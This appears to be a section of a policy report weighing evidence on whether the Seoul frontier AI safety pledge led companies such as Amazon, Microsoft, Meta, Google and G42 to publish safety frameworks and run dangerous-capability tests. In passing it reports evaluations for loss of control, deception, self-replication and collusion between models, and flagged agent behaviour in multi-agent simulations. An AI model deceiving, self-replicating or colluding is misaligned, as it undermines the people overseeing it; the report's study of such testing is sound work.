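I doubt that publicity explains most of the cluster, though, mainly because xAI published an unfinished draft. Its safety thresholds were placeholders. The limit for a virology test, for example, read "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI planned to choose the tests and set the limits in a later version, and promised an update within three months. Releasing such a draft makes more sense for a company with a document due that day than for one that only wanted good press. Microsoft's date was also a Saturday and Amazon's probably a Sunday, which are poor days for attracting coverage.

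The pledge also helped make the publicity matter, because journalists and campaigners could shame a company for having no framework much more easily once it had promised one. On 19 February The Midas Project (2025), which tracked whether signatories kept their word, announced that most of them had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both had published frameworks by the deadline.

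### Creating a framework or bringing it forward

A deadline can lead a company to write a framework it would never otherwise have written, or to publish one earlier than it would have. We can't tell these cases apart from the publication date, which gives T(1) but not T(0), when, if ever, the company would have published without the pledge.

The pledge did neither for the three frameworks that came out before it, except that the summit may have hurried Google DeepMind's along.

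For the six companies that published in the Paris rush, the pledge's effect depends on what they would have done without it. Microsoft, for example, published on 8 February 2025. If it would otherwise have waited for the EU's duties to begin on 2 August, the pledge brought its framework forward by almost six months. But the draft Code only asked companies to show their frameworks to EU officials, so Microsoft might not have published until California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. That law, in the text that METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites. In that case, the pledge brought publication forward by nearly eleven months. If Microsoft would not have published under either law, the pledge created the framework.

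A crude way to estimate T(0) for the group is to extend the earlier trend. Companies published three frameworks in the eight months before the pledge, which suggests roughly three more by the Paris summit without it. Eight late adopters had published by then, so the pledge appears to account for about five. That estimate could be too high or too low. The three earliest companies were presumably the keenest, so publication might have slowed after them without a pledge, but growing legal pressure might have sped it up. Even if five is right, it is the number of extra frameworks by 10 February 2025, and some of those might have appeared later without the pledge.

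No signatory published a new framework between March and December 2025, even though the EU's duties began in August. This weakly suggests that the pledge led to some of the existing frameworks. If the EU's duties would have led Meta, Amazon and others to publish frameworks without the pledge, one might expect at least one of the eight signatories that had none to have published one too. But companies willing to miss the Seoul deadline may also be the least affected by other pressure, so they are a poor guide to what Meta or Amazon would have done.

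### Publication dates are not test dates

Even a perfect estimate of the pledge's effect on publication would not show whether it led any company to run an extra test, because companies can test long before they publish a framework. According to Clark, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of what language models can do in cybersecurity, in April 2024. That was a month before the pledge and about ten months before Meta published its framework, which describes CyberSecEval as a tool for this kind of evaluation.

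Other companies published first and left the testing for later. xAI's draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the models xAI was already building or selling. G42 planned to introduce its framework in three phases and to spend part of the first six months setting up governance structures. Naver's 2024 framework called for checking the company's most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, but Naver later referred to that version as a "Beta".

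Microsoft's framework has two rounds of testing. The company first runs general benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and software engineering on any model that it expects to be at the frontier or that used more than 10^26 operations in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It then runs deeper tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy only on models that show frontier abilities. If none of its models showed such abilities, Microsoft could follow its framework for a year without running any of the deeper tests.

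In its framework, Amazon promised to publish information about its safety evaluations whenever it launches a frontier model, in documents such as the model's service card. Those documents should be better evidence of when Amazon ran its tests than the date on the framework.

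## Evidence from companies' own documents

Amazon published test results as it had promised, and cited its summit commitments as the reason for the tests. In July 2025, its researchers Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that the model, then the company's most capable, was safe for release "as per our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit". Microsoft, Meta, G42 and Cohere also credited an AI summit when they published their frameworks.

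A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence. But these documents also contain rules for choosing which models to test, lists of dangers and, in Amazon's case, test results, all of which are harder to fake.

### What the companies credit

Microsoft wrote that its framework "has its genesis in" the commitments it made in May 2024 with fifteen other companies. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's framework as "in line with" the Seoul commitment. G42 announced that its framework reinforced its commitment to the Seoul pledge and the Bletchley Declaration.

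Amazon's mention of Paris almost certainly refers to the pledge companies made in Seoul, because the Paris summit was its deadline for frameworks.

Meta's framework acknowledges the pledge and also copies from it. It covers only models that meet the pledge's definition of frontier AI, which it repeats word for word. It also follows the pledge's structure, with thresholds that "in the extreme" restrict development or release. If Meta had written the framework for other reasons and added a mention of Seoul to the introduction at the end, it probably would not have taken the framework's scope from the pledge. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote that Meta had not released the framework "entirely at their discretion", but it inferred this from the pledge itself, so its comment is not independent evidence.

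The pledge probably shaped what Meta wrote, but it is much less clear whether it changed what Meta tests. Meta says the framework builds on processes that already guided its releases. It has no fixed set of tests, and it starts red-teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks once a model performs well enough in relevant skills. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, describes the model card Meta published with Llama 4 that spring as brief and limited in detail. Meta may have tested Llama 4 thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell from the card.

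### What Amazon tested

Amazon has published much more. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) followed the Nova Premier report in January and repeated the link to Paris. Both reports cover the three dangers in Amazon's framework: weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, in which a model could replace human researchers in developing other dangerous models.

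| Danger | Nova Premier (July 2025) | Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, scored answers to 120 prompts. It found an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats. | Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the threshold overall but helped with planning radiological attacks. |
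| Cyberattack | Amazon's own security teams judged the model below the threshold. | Amazon's own tests put the model below the threshold. |
| Automated AI research | METR reviewed Amazon's logs and judged the model below the threshold. | METR reviewed Amazon's results and reached the same conclusion. |

The weapons tests on Nova Premier began with standard sets of questions. One set had 108 questions, each requiring the model to find and correct an error in a laboratory procedure. Nova Premier scored 48%, against 34% for its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nemesys then chose 120 further prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer blind. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model should definitely refuse. Its direct answers averaged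 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

Nova Premier showed more knowledge of cyberattacks than Nova Pro but solved no more of forty hacking puzzles. Amazon tested for automated research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a smaller, deliberately damaged language model. It worked out the damaged model's structure from error messages, then submitted a repair that crashed. METR re-scored runs from six tasks by hand and found every solution either broken or much worse than the reference solution.

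Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed. Judge models flagged the behaviour of 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents and 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold.

METR pointed out that Amazon had left its content filters on during the simulations, which could have hidden some abilities, and advised repeating some simulations with the filters off. In a hacking puzzle, a filter also stopped Nova Premier just before it produced a working attack. Krishna and colleagues present this as a sign that the safeguards work. That may be so, but Amazon's thresholds concern the model's abilities, and a test with filters on measures the product instead. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR extra information to rule out severe underestimates of the model's abilities, but METR still based its view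 mainly on results that Amazon had shared.

The most telling result came from the radiological test, in which Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics, so a test under a framework that it wrote for the pledge's deadline led it to change a product.

Amazon signed the pledge, published a framework at the deadline that committed it to assess each frontier release, and then did so at least twice. This record is fairly complete, but it doesn't show what Amazon would have done without the pledge. Amazon had already promised the White House in 2023 to test for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks, so the pledge is more likely to have added the fixed thresholds, and perhaps the tests of automated research, than to have started the testing. Comparing Nova Premier with Nova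 Pro doesn't settle this, because a test run for comparison doesn't show what Amazon tested before it released Nova Pro.

### Microsoft's framework, a year apart

Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and a revised version in February 2026. Between those dates, the EU finished its Code of Practice, and California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. Microsoft kept its sentence about Seoul word for word but made many other changes.

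| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated origin | Seoul pledge | Seoul pledge |
| Models that get the first round of tests | Those Microsoft expects to have frontier abilities, or that used more than 10^26 operations in pre-training | Those covered by frontier rules in the EU AI Act, California's law or New York's law, and heavily fine-tuned models |
| Tracked risks | Weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
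| Risks with defined thresholds | All three | The original three only |
| Repeat of the deeper tests | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The second row matters most for testing. Suppose Microsoft pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and does not expect it to be at the frontier. Under the 2025 rules, Microsoft could skip the tests. The 2026 rules require the first round if Microsoft offers the model in Europe, because the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. However, an unusually efficient model that was trained with fewer operations, but that Microsoft expected to be at the frontier, qualified automatically in 2025 and may fall outside the legal definitions in 2026.

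In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, Microsoft's first round of tests consists only of general benchmarks, and a model gets deeper tests only if it shows frontier abilities. The 2025 version defined these as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general skill, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Under that definition, a model that only matched its rivals might never have reached the deeper tests, even though matching them is enough to count as frontier AI under the pledge. The 2026 version drops the definition, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

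The risks Microsoft has added clearly reflect the EU Code. METR's template framework for companies that follow the Code lists four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft already tracked two of these in 2025. It has now added the other two and kept advanced autonomy as a fifth. So far, though, the Code has led Microsoft to add risk categories more than tests. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models for both new risks before deployment and how much of either risk to accept.

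In a change log at the end, Microsoft describes the new version as a one-year update after the completion of the Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's law, and lists the new scope, risks and review schedule. It attributes the longer gap between reviews to "regulatory obligations" and the new timing of the deeper tests to "emerging industry standards". Both changes loosen Microsoft's earlier commitments. Under the 2025 version, a model that stayed on the market unchanged would get the deeper tests at least twice a year, but under the 2026 version it might get them only once. The general benchmarks still run every six months.

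The revision also clearly anticipates New York's law. Microsoft was already using it in February 2026 to decide which models to test, although the law's duties do not begin until 2027.

Microsoft's 2026 document mentions Seoul only in a sentence of history, and removing it would not change which models Microsoft tests. Without the three laws, however, the main rule for choosing models would be empty. This seems to suggest that the testing now depends more on the laws than on the pledge, but the 2025 version's rule for choosing models does not mention Seoul either. The wording of a rule shows what it refers to, but it can't show whether Microsoft would have written the rule without the pledge.

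Most likely, the pledge led Microsoft to write the framework and the laws have since taken over much of its content. The pledge's direct effect on Microsoft's testing was therefore probably larger in 2025 than it is now. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) records that the company set up its AI Red Team, a group of specialists who attack its systems, in 2018, before the pledge. The report, from April 2025, describes the same three tracked risks as the framework, but as part of a different set of voluntary commitments, under the G7 group of rich countries. In it, Microsoft notes that the various frameworks overlap significantly in what they expect. A single test can therefore satisfy several promises at once, which is a case of overdetermination.

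### The other late adopters

The remaining frameworks are less detailed about testing. Three of the elements METR compared relate directly to testing: capability thresholds, a promise to draw out a model's full abilities, and a schedule for the tests. The late adopters with frameworks stood as follows in December 2025.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Drawing out full abilities | Schedule for tests |
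|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Nvidia | No | No | No |

Six of these companies published in the rush before the Paris summit. Four of them have all three elements, but Cohere and xAI do not. Even if the deadline pushed all six to publish, it did not lead all of them to set up a substantial testing programme.

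**Cohere** is the clearest case of a company that credits the pledge without promising to test for dangerous capabilities. In the post announcing its framework, Cohere (2025) included Seoul among "several industry commitments" and added, "We are not focused on speculative risks". In the framework itself, Cohere (2025) gives a different reason for safety work, saying that business customers expect high standards because of their own regulations and compliance policies. It rejects for now the approach of setting thresholds for catastrophic abilities, such as help with nuclear weapons or self-replication, because it considers the research behind that approach immature. It argues that existing studies of biological risk don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information such as the internet.

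Cohere's "bright line" for launching a model is that tests show no significant regression from earlier versions. Its example is a benchmark for bias in generated text. This rule would catch a model that had become more biased or less secure, but not one that had become much better at helping to make a pathogen, unless Cohere was already measuring that. Customers can ask for further tests, but a bank, for example, is unlikely to ask for one that measures help with making pathogens.

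**G42** offers better evidence of the pledge's effect. Alongside its framework, it launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that scores AI models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology risks. G42 had not made the White House promise, so there are fewer other explanations for its testing than for Amazon's or Microsoft's. There were still other influences. METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit, helped G42 with the framework, and its commercial partners include Microsoft and Nvidia, which may have had their own expectations. The leaderboard also runs on an evaluation suite from Inception, a G42 company, and some of that work may predate the pledge.

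**Naver** published its AI safety guidelines so soon after signing the pledge that it had probably begun the work earlier. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"* supports this, reporting from the Seoul summit that the guidelines would appear the following month. Lee, Naver's founder, spoke there about AI's effect on children and the need for models that respect regional cultures, topics that have little to do with testing for weapons capabilities. The company may still have timed the guidelines for a summit in its own country.

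Like Microsoft's, Naver's later version takes more account of the law. In July 2026 Edaily reported that it reflected South Korea's new Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence and Naver's strategy of building AI into its search, shopping and other services. Naver widened the framework from individual models to whole services and replaced a single standard based on performance with one that also considers context. That may suit a company whose AI mostly reaches people through its own services, but it also makes the framework less focused on what a model could do in the worst case.

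**Nvidia**'s framework covers cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination, according to METR. It assigns models to risk categories by their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, but sets no capability thresholds. **xAI**'s framework, by contrast, relies heavily on numerical scores, but describes them as thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". TIME noted in August 2025 that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, which it had launched in July. xAI could have tested the model privately, but it had not yet published any results for it under its framework.

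### Citing a pledge is cheap

These acknowledgements are weak evidence because a company can make them without doing anything else, which is why the earlier worked example gave a citation a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. G42, for example, also pledged itself to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement that governments rather than companies signed. Cohere credited the Seoul pledge but set aside the thresholds that are central to it.

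Companies also have reasons to favor one explanation over another. A firm that wants to avoid regulation benefits from crediting a voluntary pledge, because that suggests such pledges work. Once a law has passed, the same firm has good reason to tell regulators that it wrote its policy with their law in mind. Microsoft's document may therefore have changed partly because its audience did.

The best evidence that companies' mentions of the pledge are more than decoration is that some did expensive or potentially embarrassing work in its name. Examples include recruiting nearly 800 people for a weapons study and publishing the finding that a model answered dozens of prompts that experts thought it should refuse. The pledge has no monitor, so Amazon could have published its framework and stopped there, much as others did.

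The expense shows that Amazon took the testing seriously, but not which pressure led to it. By January 2026 the EU's duties had begun, Amazon had signed the Code, and California's law had just taken effect. The report on Nova Premier is better evidence of the pledge's effect because Amazon published it before any of those duties applied, though the company could already expect them. A test that no law required and no customer wanted would be stronger evidence still, but neither report describes one that clearly qualifies.

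A company's rules are stronger evidence than its general statements but weaker evidence than its tests. Microsoft's rule for choosing models is only text, but employees have to follow it and regulators can compare it with what the company does. A change in such a rule is therefore better evidence about causes than the unchanged sentence about Seoul at the front of the document.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

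Google cited the pledge in connection with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of specific tests, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

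Sixty British parliamentarians objected on 29 August, in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, accuses the company of a "troubling breach of trust". It relies on paragraph VIII of the pledge, which concerns the part that outsiders play in assessments. The signatories asked Google to:

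1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it,
2. publish a timetable for its safety reports, and
3. name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it.

Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and said that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. But it acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

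In April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, had defended the timing of the model card, telling TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card once the model went into full production. TIME pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The letter seems right that a model anyone on the internet can use has been released, whatever its label.

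Whether Google broke the pledge depends on which promise is meant. There is no public sign that it skipped its own tests. It could argue that it never promised government testing before release, since the pledge calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Its compliance is weakest on the promise of transparency in paragraph VIII. For five months Google did not say whether the British institute had been involved, even when journalists asked. The pledge sets no deadline for such explanations, so Google can claim that it eventually complied, but that is a poor reading of a promise to be transparent.

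The episode suggests that the pledge had little effect on whether Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google had a framework before Seoul and, by its own account, ran the tests before release. The pledge probably had some effect on what the public learned. It gave the parliamentarians a specific paragraph to cite, and Google responded to their letter by confirming the institute's role and naming other testers. The pledge was not the only cause of this disclosure, because critics had already complained in April that the missing model card broke Google's promises to the White House and under the G7 code.

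Other signatories have had similar trouble. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously. That year OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI may well have been right under the pledge's definition of frontier AI.

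## Evidence from comparing signatories with other developers

Developers that never signed the Seoul pledge give a rough idea of what the signatories would have done without it. The comparison has to exclude Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because their frameworks predate the pledge and including them would credit the pledge with their earlier work. That leaves the seventeen signatories that adopted frameworks later.

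### Nine of seventeen

By December 2025, nine of the seventeen had published a framework for severe risks. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published other documents that METR described as responses to the pledge, so a generous count would be eleven.

The number seems to have stayed the same in 2026. The March 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still counted twelve frameworks, the same nine plus the three early ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none. METR's December list is the latest count for the other four.

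### Five developers that never signed

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Apple form a reasonable comparison group. The first three are Chinese companies that release strong models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a non-profit research institute with state backing.

Only the Shanghai laboratory has clearly published a framework. It did so in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The document sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict a model's development or release. For biological risks it prescribes specific tests, including LAB-Bench, which Anthropic also used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the laboratory offered the framework as an example for other developers to adopt, so it arguably makes no promise about the laboratory's own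 models.

The Future of Life Institute found no framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR's list includes none from Moonshot or Apple, but it also omits the Shanghai framework and possibly others.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which developers are in each group.

| Comparison | Signatories with a framework | Non-signatories with a framework | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty signatories | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 40 points |
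| Late adopters only | 9 of 17 (53%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 33 points |
| Late adopters, counting Magic as a non-signatory | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 17 points |
| American late adopters against Apple | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 75 points |
| Chinese developers only | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | −25 points |

The start-up Magic joined the pledge about seven months after it published, so it belongs with the non-signatories if companies are grouped by their status on the day they published. Moving it there halves the gap.

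Even the 33-point gap could easily be chance. Ten of the 22 developers in that row have frameworks. If signing made no difference, there would still be about a 22% chance that at most one of the five non-signatories had a framework.

Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce are poor comparisons for signatories such as Amazon and Meta because they are not competing to build the most advanced models. All three promised the White House in 2023 to test their models but never signed in Seoul, and METR lists no framework from any of them. Including them would widen the gap between signatories and non-signatories, but their lack of a framework is very weak evidence of what Amazon or Meta would have done without the pledge.

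### Why counting frameworks favours the pledge

Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, and DeepSeek and Apple did not, so signatories would be expected to be more likely to have one. The pledge may have caused that difference, but a count of frameworks measures its effect on published documents, not on testing.

Test results are a fairer measure, because any developer can publish them alongside a new model. The Future of Life Institute looked for dangerous-capability tests in the documentation of nine developers' flagship models, and a panel of seven experts graded each company on these and many other practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported extensive tests. The other six looked like this:

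| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Dangers tested for, according to its own documents | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, loss of control | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, deception | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | None | 0.47 |
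| Mistral AI | Yes | None | 0.33 |

Two of the four signatories reported tests, and neither of the two non-signatories did. This is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because if signing made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that both companies that reported tests were signatories.

Most of the gap in overall scores also comes from the three early companies. Signatories average 1.45 and non-signatories 0.67, but without those three companies the signatories' average falls to 0.80. The remaining gap probably overstates the pledge's effect, because signing it is one of the index's 37 indicators and the quality of a company's framework is one of the six areas the panel graded.

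Within China, where the companies face the same regulator, Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, and their scores differ by 0.01.

Meta and xAI also reported very different amounts of testing. Meta tested its model Muse Spark with its refusals removed and gave it tools and repeated attempts at hacking puzzles, up to thirty on some. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released it only with safeguards that it judged had reduced the risk. xAI reported scores for Grok 4.1 on a few question sets and a set of hacking puzzles. It did not assign the model a risk level or report anything on automated AI research.

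The Muse Spark report is far more detailed than the brief card that Meta published with Llama 4 in the spring of 2025. Meta had already signed the pledge and published its framework by then, so neither can explain the improvement by itself. One possible cause is California's law, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model.

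### Tests outside the reports

A company with "none" in the table may still test its models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack ability but did not disclose the results. If the report is right, a non-signatory ran the kind of tests the pledge was meant to encourage, and a comparison of published results would miss them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai laboratory did publish results, for dangers that included self-replication and collusion between models.

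Z.ai's report on GLM-5 gave a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute did not count this as a risk assessment, because Z.ai presented the score as a sign of the model's quality. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 as part of its assessment of cyber risk. A pledge might change how a company uses a test without changing whether it runs one, and counting tests would not reveal that effect.

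Outsiders also test models from both signatories and other developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from fifteen developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, although Moonshot never signed the pledge. The existence of a test for a model is therefore no sign that its developer signed.

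### Late adopters that had already promised to test

Some late adopters had started this work before Seoul, as Meta did with CyberSecEval and Microsoft with its red team. Five of the nine that published frameworks (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) had also promised the White House in 2023 to red-team their models. According to Wang and colleagues, that promise covered dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattack and autonomous control of systems. The Seoul frameworks address nearly the same dangers.

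Of the other four, G42 and xAI are the best candidates for having started testing because of the pledge. Magic wrote its framework before it joined, and Naver's framework has no capability thresholds. G42 has a public leaderboard of risk scores. xAI is the weaker candidate because its card for Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025, three months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began.

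The pledge could still have led the five companies that had already promised to test to do so more regularly or to tie their tests to thresholds, as it probably did at Amazon.

### Studies that score compliance

Three groups have scored companies on how well they keep promises like these. None of the scores estimates the pledge's effect, although people sometimes quote them as if they did.

| Study | Companies scored | What the score covers | Result |
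|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 White House signatories | Public evidence that the company did what it promised, up to 31 December 2024 | Average 53%, range 13% to 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies with a framework | Written commitments, against standards from other risky industries | Median 18%, range 8% to 34% |
| The Midas Project | 16 original Seoul signatories | Whether each had met the pledge's terms by the Paris deadline | Ten fell short, six got an F, best grade B− |

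Wang and colleagues split the eight White House promises into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications and gave a 1 if they found enough evidence that the company had met the indicator. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Only three of the thirty indicators are about red-teaming, and a few more are about reporting the results. The rest cover matters such as watermarks, privacy and child protection, so a company's total score is a poor measure of how well it tests for dangerous capabilities.

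Two patterns in the scores are relevant to selection effects. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and the six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The overall average implies that the other ten averaged at most about 47%.

Early signing might have caused the higher scores, since the first seven companies had seventeen months to act before the cut-off and Apple had five. But keen companies also tend to sign first. The study can't separate these explanations because it includes only companies that made a promise and does not compare them before and after they signed. The automated part of the search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could get credit for work it finished months before it signed.

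Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would get 51%.

Risk analysis and evaluation is the part of their scoring closest to capability tests. It covers how much risk a company will accept and the measurable thresholds that follow from that. The median score for this part was 17%, and copying every best practice would raise it only to 28%, the lowest maximum of the four parts. Even the best frameworks are vague about which test result would make a company act.

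These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Every company in the study has a framework, so the study offers no comparison with developers that have none. SaferAI also helped G42 with its framework, so it was partly scoring its own advice.

The Midas Project checked whether the original sixteen signatories had kept their pledge. In February 2025 it found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge, and it gave six of those ten an F. Six of the original signatories had no severe-risk framework at the time, so they are probably the ones that received an F. The other four had published something, but the group found it incomplete.

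But how well a company kept the pledge doesn't show whether the pledge changed its behaviour. Anthropic got the Midas Project's best grade, a B−, but it had published its framework eight months before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it. Conversely, a company that wrote a weak framework only because it signed would get a poor grade, even though the pledge had changed its behaviour.

### Which signatories kept the promise

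The seventeen late adopters differ from one another in ways that probably affect testing whether or not a company signs anything.

| Late adopters | Number | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| American | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Chinese | 3 | 0 |
| From elsewhere | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Had promised the White House to test | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Had made no such promise | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety frameworks. They are among the largest companies in the world, they sell in Europe, where the AI Act applies, and reporters and campaigners follow them closely. The smaller or more distant signatories did much worse, with some exceptions.

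Size and country do not fully explain how signatories responded to the pledge. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi and both signed on the first day, but only G42 published a framework. G42 had American partners, including Microsoft, and outside help with the drafting. In South Korea, Naver published a framework for severe risks, while the much larger Samsung wrote one for AI on its devices.

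Mistral's behavior is the hardest to explain by outside pressure alone. It is a French company, as subject to European law as any other developer, and it had signed the pledge. It still published no framework, and its leaders have often played down severe risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. This suggests that a company that does not believe in the danger can resist a good deal of pressure.

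Apple is the closest to an opposite case, a large American company under heavy scrutiny that never signed the Seoul pledge. It made the White House promise in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features, and has no framework on METR's list. If Apple is comparable to Amazon or Microsoft, scrutiny and the White House promise were not enough without the pledge. But Apple doesn't compete to release the most capable models, so it may have seen no need for a framework. It is also only one company, compared with six American late adopters, so the comparison is weak evidence.

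These cases fit the earlier example of a company that tests only when the pressures on it add up to 3, with the pledge counting for 2, so that the pledge leads to testing only when combined with another pressure. On that reading, the signatories that published nothing show that the pledge was not sufficient, but they don't show whether it was necessary for Amazon or Microsoft, which were under several pressures at once.

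### The three Chinese signatories

Compliance with the pledge was lowest among Chinese signatories. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled it. Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026. 01.AI and MiniMax had joined only three days before the deadline.

China already required companies to have their models assessed before release, but for different dangers from those in the Seoul pledge. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they must show that the models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, mostly related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability.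 A company has good reason to spend its testing budget on these required checks, which a Seoul framework would not help it pass.

State researchers examine some of the dangers that the pledge covers, in models from both signatories and non-signatories. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-experts could use the models to produce complete attack code. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute has since invited companies to register for a new round.

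The Chinese companies outside the pledge had made similar promises at home. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance were among the seventeen developers that signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024, which include a promise to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards, with red-teaming. Singer (2025) pointed out this overlap a few weeks later in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*.

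DeepSeek and Alibaba complicate the comparison because they made a different pledge, in China. If its drafters borrowed from the Seoul text, the Seoul pledge also influenced the comparison group, and the gap between the groups understates the Seoul pledge's effect. If the drafters would have written much the same thing anyway, the comparison shows only that signing in Seoul added little to a Chinese pledge.

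Z.ai appears to pay some attention to severe risks. Of the chief executives of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Z.ai's signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, unlike xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

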